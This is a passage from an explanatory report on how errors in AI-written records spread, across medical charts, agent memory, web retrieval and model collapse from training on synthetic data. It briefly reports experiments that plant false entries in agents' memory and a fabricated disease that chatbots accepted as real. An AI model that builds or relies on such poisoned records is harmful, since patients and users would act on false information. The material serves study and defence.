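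A clinician on the research team reviewed 24 pairs of summaries without knowing which came from the altered charts. The clinician and the AI evaluator agreed in 22 pairs on whether the inserted statement had carried over into the summary. But the clinician judged only 14 of the 24 insertions to be errors, and considered most of the others reasonable for the patient. The main percentages therefore partly measure how often a model repeats a sensible suggestion.

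Seven of the 14 genuine errors reappeared in the summaries, and the clinician thought five of those would probably lead to unnecessary tests or a change in care. Because the researchers had picked the sample so that half the pairs showed propagation, seven out of 14 is not a propagation rate.

The database's terms required models that the researchers could run on their own computers, so all of them were open-weight, and the results may not apply to the strongest commercial systems. The insertions were synthetic, and nearly all of them named the condition by its official billing title, which clinicians seldom do. The experiment also covered only one round of writing and reading, so we can't tell from it whether an error fades or accumulates after ten rounds.

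### Copying forward in human-written charts

Long before AI scribes existed, doctors spread old text through charts by copying the previous day's note and editing it. Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia (2022), in *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record*, searched 104 million notes from the Penn Medicine hospitals for runs of ten words that had already appeared in the same patient's record. They found that 50.1 per cent of all words were duplicates. The share grew from 33 per cent in notes written in 2015 to 54 per cent in those written in 2020, and nearly half of the duplicated text came from a different author.

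Steinkamp and colleagues blame record systems rather than careless doctors for copied notes. The systems require a new document for each visit, so copying is the main way to keep important facts where the next doctor will see them. But copying also multiplies mistakes, until there are too many copies to correct and no way to mark the information as wrong.

In *The Growing Use of Copy-Paste and Its Impact on Creation and Propagation*, Grattan, Florig and colleagues (2026) checked the accuracy of copied text in an intensive care unit in Portland, Oregon. One reviewer compared the copied parts of 173 notes by junior doctors with test results, orders and medication records, and found 521 errors, about three per note. At least one error appeared in 86 per cent of the notes. In one note, the line "No new imaging" came from a two-day-old note, although the patient had had two scans in the previous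 24 hours.

Copying may not have caused all these errors. The reviewer did not check typed text for comparison, and 61 per cent of the errors were omissions, which a doctor can also make when typing. Only outdated statements, which made up 11 per cent of the errors, became more common as the share of copied text rose. Copying would most obviously produce this kind of error, because a statement that was true when first written may no longer be true when it is copied.

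An AI summary is harder to trace than a copied note. A copy keeps the original wording, so software can find every copy by searching for that wording. But a model may reword "stopped the blood thinner on 3 May" as "not anticoagulated since early May", which a search for ten matching words would miss.

### False entries in an agent's memory

Outside medicine, many AI agents keep short notes about past conversations, called long-term memory, and consult them in later conversations. These notes are much like a medical chart that one system both writes and reads.

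Liu and Zhao (2026), in *Memory Is a Derivation*, examined 400 such notes from two collections of long conversations. Between 17 and 21 per cent remained unsupported even after a wider search of the earlier conversation. Often each fact in a note was right but the combination was wrong. For example, a note might say that a user moved to Boston for a new job when the user had mentioned the job and the move but never linked them. A note can also record a plan as something already done, as the scribe did with "wanted me off it".

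A second model could check each note before the agent saves it, but the three models Liu and Zhao tried let through 59 to 89 per cent of the unsupported notes, depending on the model and the method. These figures are approximate because AI models made most of the judgements about which notes were unsupported.

Other experiments have measured the effect of planted errors. *MemDoctor* (2026) found that altering a fact in an agent's memory raised its rate of wrong answers by 43 percentage points. The agent quoted the altered entry in 97 per cent of those wrong answers, and 80 per cent of the alterations were still in memory when the conversation ended.

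In *When Errors Become Memories*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) planted one false answer in each of 144 conversations and traced two ways it could persist. The system could save the answer to memory, or the user could believe it and base the next question on it. Repairing the memory removed 70.2 per cent of the remaining error, repairing only the line of questioning removed 27.5 per cent, and doing both removed 98.3 per cent. Sometimes the error disappeared from ordinary answers but returned when the researchers asked about it directly. The models were small, but the result suggests that correcting a chatbot in conversation may not fully remove an error.

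### Search results written by AI

Many chatbots search the web and base their answers on the pages they find. *RAG Collapse* (Druck and Smith, 2026) simulates what happens when some of those pages are articles based on the chatbot's own earlier answers. The researchers took questions such as who the best streamers on the video site Twitch are, and started with pages that ChatGPT or Google's AI had cited. In each round, a model answered the question ten times, and the researchers turned one or more of its answers into articles for the next round.

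The ten answers ended up essentially the same in 79.6 per cent of 1,528 simulations. In the most realistic version, a search tool chose passages from a growing pool of original and AI-written pages. Among 742 questions comparing things such as products or people, the share with uniform answers rose from 7 per cent at the start to 74 per cent at the end. The models cited their own articles more often than their number would predict, even after the researchers allowed for quality.

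The simulations added no new human-written pages, so they probably exaggerate the speed of the effect. The questions also had no single correct answer, so the models lost variety rather than accuracy. But when Druck and Smith ran the Twitch question nine times, each run settled on a different set of streamers. A few chance choices in the early rounds had decided each list, so ten identical answers within one run were not evidence that those streamers were the best.

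Yu, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, studied how AI-written articles affect which pages a search system picks. For each of 1,000 questions, they collected ten web pages, then added up to twenty AI-written articles that combined material from those ten. When the AI articles made up 67 per cent of the pool, they filled about 80 per cent of the top ten results. The accuracy of the final answers stayed between about 68 and 71 per cent, so a company that tracked only accuracy would not notice the shift. A user who saw several articles agree might not realise that they all drew on the same few pages.

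Some search models rank AI-written text above human text with the same meaning. *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* (Xion and Nejdl, 2026) attributes this preference to training, not to the technology itself. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) suggests that the models learn to treat superficial features as signs of relevance. If so, developers may be able to train the preference away.

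Such a loop can include people, as the case of an invented disease shows. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* describes how Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher in Sweden, and her team made up an eye condition called bixonimania. In early 2024 they put out two blog posts and two fake research papers about it, and at least one paper contained the sentence "This entire paper is made up."

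In April 2024 Microsoft's Copilot described bixonimania as "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT also treated it as real. The companies probably hadn't had time to retrain their models on the posts, so the chatbots may well have found them by searching. Some scientists then cited the fake papers in their own work, and a journal retracted one such article in March 2026. Until then, anyone checking a chatbot's answer could have found support for it in a peer-reviewed journal.

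### Why two records that agree may count as one

A second record that agrees with the first adds evidence only if it could have come out differently when the first was wrong. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 patients like the one on the blood thinner have stopped taking it, and that the scribe writes "stopped" for 90 per cent of the patients who have stopped and, by mistake, for 10 per cent of those who haven't. These figures are invented to keep the arithmetic simple.

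The scribe then writes "stopped" for 180 patients who have stopped and 80 who haven't. If a doctor reads "stopped" in one patient's note, the chance that it is true is 180 out of 260, or 69 per cent.

If a hospital nurse questions every patient again without seeing the note, and makes mistakes at the same rates, both records will contain "stopped" for 162 patients who have stopped (90 per cent of 180) and for only 8 who haven't (10 per cent of 80). When "stopped" appears in both records, the chance that it is true rises to 162 out of 170, or 95 per cent.

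But if the second record is an AI summary that repeats the note, it will contain "stopped" for all 260 patients. The chance that the line is true stays at 69 per cent, and more summaries would not change it. A reader who mistook the summary for separate evidence would put the risk of error at 5 per cent when it is 31 per cent.

Many records fall between these extremes. For example, a nurse who has read the note might ask the patient, "You've stopped your blood thinner, haven't you?" The answer gives the nurse new information, but the leading question makes the patient more likely to say yes.

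Independent evidence can prevent much of the harm. In the *MemDoctor* tests, an altered memory raised the rate of wrong answers by 68 points when the agent had no other evidence, but by only 10 points when other records or saved images still supported the right answer. To benefit, a model has to identify which records are independent. The experiment on agents' logs suggests that models often can't, because they labeled far more of their evidence as corroborated than a mechanical rule did.

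### What labels would let a reading model do

If every passage in a chart had a provenance label giving its author, date and source, a model could trace the scribe's note and the hospital's summary to the same consultation and count them as one piece of evidence. In their audit, Liu and Zhao likewise did not treat earlier memories as independent evidence for a claim drawn from the same conversations. A model reading the chart could also check the transcript when a line affects treatment, or ignore an AI summary when the chart still contains the notes it summarizes. If a clinician later corrected the scribe's note, software could find every entry based on it.

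Epic, the record system in the Portland hospital, already sorts every character of a note into one of 12 categories by origin. Grattan and colleagues used these categories to distinguish copied text, template text, and text that a doctor had typed or dictated. Character labels are enough for copied text, but an AI summary restates old claims in new words, so each claim would need a link to its source.

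Such links are often incomplete when a model supplies them. Liu and Zhao found that nearly 60 per cent of the memories that seemed unsupported by their cited passages had support elsewhere in the conversation. One checking model, Gemma-4-31B, kept 58 per cent of these valid memories when it was given only the citations and 95.5 per cent when it was given the wider history. A hospital model that rejected every claim with an incomplete link could discard the record of a real allergy.

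It is also uncertain how well models would use the labels. Liu and colleagues provided the time and type of each note but did not test whether a warning about AI authorship would have changed the summaries. A hospital could avoid relying on the model's judgement by controlling what the model reads. Yu and colleagues propose checking where a web page's content came from before the page enters a search index. Similarly, a hospital could keep AI summaries where doctors can open them but later models don't read them by default. This would withhold little information from the models, since a summary made only from the chart should add no facts.

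## AI-written records as training data

The blood-thinner patient's chart may eventually help to train a new AI model. So far, models have only read the false line "patient stopped the blood thinner on 3 May", and a hospital could stop them from repeating it by hiding that line. Training is harder to undo because it builds patterns from the records into the model. If the hospital found the mistake after training, it might have to retrain the model to be sure of removing the mistake's influence.

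### How a chart becomes training text

Developers often start with a general model trained on web text, then train it further on medical records (fine-tuning). A hospital exports its notes and removes names and other identifying details. The developers split the notes into sections, drop incomplete sections and train the model to predict the text of the rest.

AI-written text is easy to lose track of in this process. If a record system lists whoever signed a note as its author, a developer who asks for doctors' notes will also get notes that an AI scribe drafted. Epic's record of where each character came from helps only if the hospital exports it with the text. Laws can restrict who trains on records, as California's SB 524 does for police vendors, but such restrictions don't help developers identify AI-written text that was never labeled.

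One company's AI scribe could influence an unconnected company's diagnostic model if that model is trained on the scribe's notes. *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025) examines this kind of unintentional learning between models.

### How a rare finding disappears

In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) used the term "model collapse" for what happens when each generation of models learns from the previous one's output. The models first lose information about rare cases. Later, their output narrows until it bears little resemblance to the original data.

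Chance alone can cause the early losses. Suppose a hospital has 2,000 records, and two of them mention a rare finding, a rate of 1 in 1,000. A model learns this rate perfectly and writes 2,000 new notes. Each note has a 0.999 chance of lacking the finding, so the chance that all of them lack it is 0.999²⁰⁰⁰, or about 13.5 per cent. If that happens and the next model trains only on those notes, it learns that the finding never occurs, and no later model can recover it without fresh human data.

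The finding could also survive in just one note, which has a 27 per cent chance. The next model would then learn a rate of 1 in 2,000, and its own notes would have a 37 per cent chance of omitting the finding altogether. Luck can also push the count up, but a count of zero is permanent, so the risk of loss grows with every round:

| Rounds of AI-written notes | Chance that the finding has disappeared |
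|---|---|
| 1 | 13.5% |
| 2 | 28% |
| 3 | 39% |
| 4 | 47% |
| 5 | 54% |

These figures follow from a formula in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024). The time it takes to lose an item is roughly proportional to how often it appeared in the original data, so small hospitals and very rare diseases are most at risk. A hospital network with 20,000 records and 20 cases would have only a 0.2 per cent chance of losing the finding within five rounds.

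New human-written records can restore a lost finding. If they made up 200 of the 2,000 records in each training set, each round would have an 18 per cent chance of including at least one case of it. The finding would return after five or six rounds on average, though the models might soon lose it again.

Real language models do more than copy frequencies. They may retain information about a disease from textbooks in their earlier training data, which would slow the loss. But developers often set them to favour likely wording, which would speed it up. Shumailov and colleagues also note that, besides chance, errors can come from a model too simple to represent the data or from a flawed training procedure.

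Researchers trained a small language model on Wikipedia text, then trained each later generation on text produced by the one before. Without any of the original text, later generations became worse at predicting real text. When each generation's training data included a random 10 per cent of the original text, performance declined only slightly.

### Adding to the original data

Hospitals normally keep their old charts when they train a model. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) trained small language models on children's stories, and in each round they either replaced the existing data with AI-written stories or added AI-written stories to it. Replacing the data made each generation of models worse at predicting the original kind of text, while adding to it kept performance the same or improved it.

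In a simple statistical model, the growth of error provably depends on whether new data replace the old or are added to them. If new data replace the old, every round of training adds the same amount of error, so the total grows without limit. If the data accumulate, the second round adds a quarter as much error as the first, the third a ninth, and so on, so the total never exceeds about 1.64 times the first round's error.

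OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the original stories in this experiment, so the results show the value of keeping the first collection, whether people or AI wrote it. The experiment also measured average error, which can stay low while rare details disappear. In a test on pictures of faces, the models that kept all the data still produced both men and women, but no longer seemed to produce glasses or accessories.

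In *Position* (2025), Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues found eight definitions of model collapse in 28 publications, which explains some of the disagreement. In one image experiment, the error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. The researchers who ran it called this collapse because the models had become worse. Gerstgrasser's team took the same result as evidence that accumulating data avoids collapse, because the error had stopped growing.

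Researchers now largely agree that a chain of models trained only on its own output will deteriorate, and that keeping the original data can prevent average error from growing without limit. Schaeffer and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the accumulation experiments, consider a general breakdown of AI models unlikely. But they expect models to lose some rare data and can't say how much or how quickly. The prediction about rare data matters more for medicine, because a model can be accurate for most patients and still miss a rare disease.

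Researchers still disagree about how much AI-written data is safe to train on. *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a proof that as little as 0.1 per cent AI-written data can stop a model from improving as it grows. This is consistent with the accumulation results, because a model can stop improving without getting worse. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) argues that the source of the data matters more than whether it is synthetic. In its theory, a model trained entirely on AI output can remain sound if that output comes from a stable source. An AI scribe might be stable in this sense if its supplier never retrains it on notes it wrote, but it would still make mistakes.

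### Chest X-ray reports after four rounds

Medical researchers have since tested this training loop on hospital data and analysed more than 800,000 synthetic items, including clinical text, X-ray reports and X-ray images. In each main test, they trained the first model on real data and each of the next four only on the previous model's output.

The test of X-ray reports is the most informative because every model was given the same 9,781 real images and only the reports used for training changed. By the fourth synthetic round, the share of unique reports had fallen from 96.2 to 0.9 per cent, and the vocabulary had shrunk from 8,186 words to 94. Detection of fluid around the lungs fell from 83 per cent to almost zero. The rate of reports that wrongly described patients with serious findings as having nothing wrong rose from 13.3 to 40.3 per cent.

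The results for pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) are harder to interpret. In their summary, the researchers describe it as vanishing from AI-written content. One of their measurements shows detection falling from 82 to 30 per cent, but another shows the share of reports identifying it rising from 34.2 to 95.2 per cent. About 95 per cent of the same model's reports also described the patient as normal. A report that identifies a collapsed lung is unlikely to call the patient normal, so the second measurement may have counted phrases such as "no pneumothorax".

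Rarity does not explain all the losses. In a related set of X-rays, the researchers' software identified an enlarged heart in 65 per cent of the images and fluid around the lungs in 58 per cent, yet the last report-writing model detected few cases of either. It apparently kept producing a few reassuring stock reports. Rarity better explains the results of the synthetic image test, in which common conditions stayed fairly stable while pneumonia appeared less often. The share of images that appeared to show men also rose from 53 to 70 per cent.

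The researchers describe the later models as increasingly confident. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text more easily and equals 1 when it predicts every word with certainty. In a text-only test, the final model scored 1.08 on its own reports but 211.5 on real ones. A hospital that tested the model only on the model's own reports would miss the problem. But the rise in false reassurance is more direct evidence of danger to patients, because perplexity measures only how predictable the text is.

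Two doctors also edited 100 AI-written discharge summaries until they were fit for use. They changed an average of 57 per cent of the text even when the model had been trained on human summaries, and 88 per cent when the text came from the last two models in the chain.

The researchers then tried three remedies on the text-only reports: mixing in real reports, adding more synthetic ones and filtering for quality. The filter kept the synthetic reports that most resembled real ones and favoured unusual real reports to preserve variety.

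| Training data in each round | Perplexity on real reports | Distinct words in the output |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic only | 211.5 | 62 |
| Synthetic only, growing to five times as much | 346.6 | 84 |
| 25% real | 8.19 | 43 |
| 25% real, with filtering | 8.09 | 93 |

More synthetic text made the models worse at predicting real reports. Mixing in real reports restored most of that ability. Perplexity fell to 6.81 when half the reports were real and 6.21 when three-quarters were, compared with about 5.4 for the first model.

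The models recovered much less of their vocabulary, which had started in the thousands of words. With 25 per cent real reports and no filtering, they used even fewer distinct words than with no real reports. Filtering more than doubled the number, to 93, but that is still far too few for radiology. Filtering helped more with images, where 25 per cent real data with filtering worked almost as well as 50 per cent without it. The researchers concluded that substantial protection might require 50 to 75 per cent real data.

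### How closely the experiment resembles a hospital

The main tests discarded all the human-written reports after the first round, which a hospital would have little reason to do. The researchers also used small or older models, including GPT-2 from 2019. The two doctors edited the synthetic text only to measure its quality, and their corrections did not go back into the training data. The experiment therefore can't show how much ordinary editing would slow the decline.

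Editing AI drafts would probably help, but the doctors in Taylor's hospital pilot typically changed little of the wording. Reviewers also tend to miss omissions, so a rare finding that a draft leaves out is likely to stay out of the record.

Hospitals also have the advantage that new patients keep arriving. In the text-only tests, GPT-2 generated reports without any patient to describe. An AI scribe works from a real consultation, so its notes can include a rare disease whenever a patient has it. The X-ray test shows that this protection is limited, because its models were given real patients' images in every round but were trained on reports that left out the findings.

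The experiment shows what could happen if a hospital trained its AI model only on unchecked AI reports and ignored its archive. A hospital that keeps its old charts and edits new notes should see a slower and smaller decline. Nobody has measured the decline in a working hospital, and the four laboratory rounds can't be converted into years.

### Missing findings and false claims

Training on AI-written records could make a model forget rare findings or learn false claims. Most of the evidence concerns forgetting. In the X-ray test, average detection of serious findings fell from 80 to 8 per cent, while the fabrication rate stayed at about 20 per cent. Shumailov and colleagues found that later models wrote text the original would never have produced, but they did not trace a particular false claim from a record into a model.

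One false line about a blood thinner would probably have little effect on a model trained on thousands of charts, but the same kind of error in many charts is more worrying. If AI scribes regularly add physical examinations that never happened to notes of telephone calls, a model trained on those notes could learn that telephone calls include examinations. A standard sentence about patients' consent could spread a false claim in the same way.

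Copying can give a claim more influence during training. Researchers examined what an AI system had extracted from 167,034 patient narratives. They classified 79.4 per cent of it as redundant and only 10.9 per cent as unique text worth training on. Longer, more complicated cases produced more entries and so received extra weight. Removing duplicates before training improved a medical model's recognition of diseases. Doing so might also reduce the weight of a copied false claim, unless the copies were reworded.

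Remedies for model collapse may do little about false claims. Human-written records can keep a rare disease in the training data, but other patients' charts don't contradict a false statement about one patient's medication. A filter that selects realistic text would also keep a false but realistic statement about a blood thinner.

### Shih's proposal for marks and vaults

In *Clinical Model Autophagy* (2026), Shih, an independent researcher and doctor in Taiwan, proposes quarantining AI-written text before developers can train on it. Record systems would mark every AI-assisted entry, and hospitals would keep a separate store of documents written without generative AI, which Shih calls a "Human Vault". Shih acknowledges that the clinical danger is still theoretical, and the proposal has not been tested.

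A hospital could mark AI-written text with a watermark, a signed label in the record's metadata (the information stored alongside the text), or both. A watermark is a pattern in the text that software can detect later, for example a slight statistical preference for certain words. It stays in copied text, but a doctor who rewrites sentences weakens it, and a one-line medication entry has few words to carry the pattern. A metadata label survives editing, but it is lost if someone pastes the text into a new note or exports the text alone.

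Shih wants the software to add the marks automatically, so that doctors have no extra work. A single label for the whole note would still be too crude, because a developer who excluded every marked note would also lose correct sentences that doctors had added to AI drafts, such as one about a rare finding. Labels for individual passages would preserve those sentences, but they require record systems that track edits closely.

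A mark also does not show whether an entry is true, as Shih acknowledges. The vault would hold documents such as pathology reports and signed discharge summaries, but only if no generative AI had helped to write them. This rule would exclude an AI-drafted note that a nurse had checked line by line against a recording, while admitting a human-written note full of outdated copied text.

A hospital could instead include AI-drafted text in its training data after someone has checked it against its source. According to *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026), checked synthetic data can work much better for training than unchecked synthetic data, and sometimes better than the full set of human-written data. But *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) finds that a checker's bias affects whether such filtering helps.

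Rare diseases make it harder to filter synthetic records. Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026) proved in *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* that filtering can speed up the loss of variety if the reference data are incomplete. For example, a small hospital that has never treated a certain disease might reject every synthetic record of it as unrealistic. They reduced the problem by combining information from several institutions without sharing the raw records. A hospital should therefore be wary of a filter trained only on its own patients' records.

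### Cost and ageing data

Shih expects marking to require expensive changes to old record systems, and hospitals' systems may not be able to read one another's labels. Strict quarantine also reduces the amount of training data. Suppose a hospital writes 100,000 notes a year, 80,000 of them with AI. If it wants at least half of its training data to be human-written, it can use the 20,000 human notes and up to 20,000 AI-assisted ones. If it wants at least 75 per cent to be human-written, the maximum total falls from 40,000 notes to about 26,700.

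The human notes may also be unrepresentative, because they would come disproportionately from clinics that can't afford a scribe, doctors who dislike the software and patients who refuse to be recorded. Shih recommends regular checks for demographic gaps, partly because older records can preserve past prejudice. Those checks should cover diseases and types of clinic as well as patients' age and sex.

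Hospitals already have a large supply of text from before language models, and storing it securely is much cheaper than creating it again. But medicine changes, so an archive of this text also needs new human-written entries. The X-ray reports written by humans in the medical experiment date from 2011 to 2016, so a model trained only on them would have no data on COVID-19. Every year, though, fewer doctors may be writing notes without AI.

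A hospital could reserve a small random sample of visits for notes written without AI. In a network with a million visits a year, 2 per cent would yield 20,000 notes and about 20 cases of a finding that occurs once in 1,000 visits. Doctors would need extra time to write these notes and would have to know in advance not to use the AI scribe. Choosing the visits at random would avoid relying on clinics that happened not to have the software. For much rarer diseases, the hospital would also have to collect confirmed cases deliberately.

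### Finding unmarked AI text afterwards

If a hospital has not marked its AI-written notes, people will have difficulty identifying them later by style. Experienced police supervisors could not tell which reports had been written with AI, and doctors' edits make AI-written notes harder to distinguish from human ones. Human notes also contain templates and copied passages, which detection software could mistake for AI writing.

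Even a good detector would miss many AI-written notes. Suppose, for illustration, that half of 10,000 notes are AI-written, and that the detector catches 90 per cent of them but wrongly flags 5 per cent of the human ones. Removing every flagged note would leave 4,750 human notes and 500 AI notes, so almost a tenth of the remaining notes would be AI-written. It would also remove 250 human notes, possibly including the hospital's only record of a rare disease.

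*SynthSentry* (2026) addresses how to decide whether an unlabelled collection contains synthetic text. It argues that earlier research on collapse described the damage but offered no procedure for detecting such text. Its method checks for missing rare content, because averages can hide that loss. This could warn a developer that a collection needs closer inspection, but a small clinic's human-written records may also lack rare cases. Even a correct warning about the collection would not identify which notes to remove.

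The date of a note is a simpler clue to whether AI wrote it. A hospital that knows when each department started using an AI scribe can treat earlier notes as probably human-written and later ones as uncertain. The hospital needs only a list of start dates, which it can compile from contracts and login records while it still has them. This method will miss text that doctors pasted from a chatbot before the official start, and it will wrongly cast doubt on later notes by doctors who never used the scribe.
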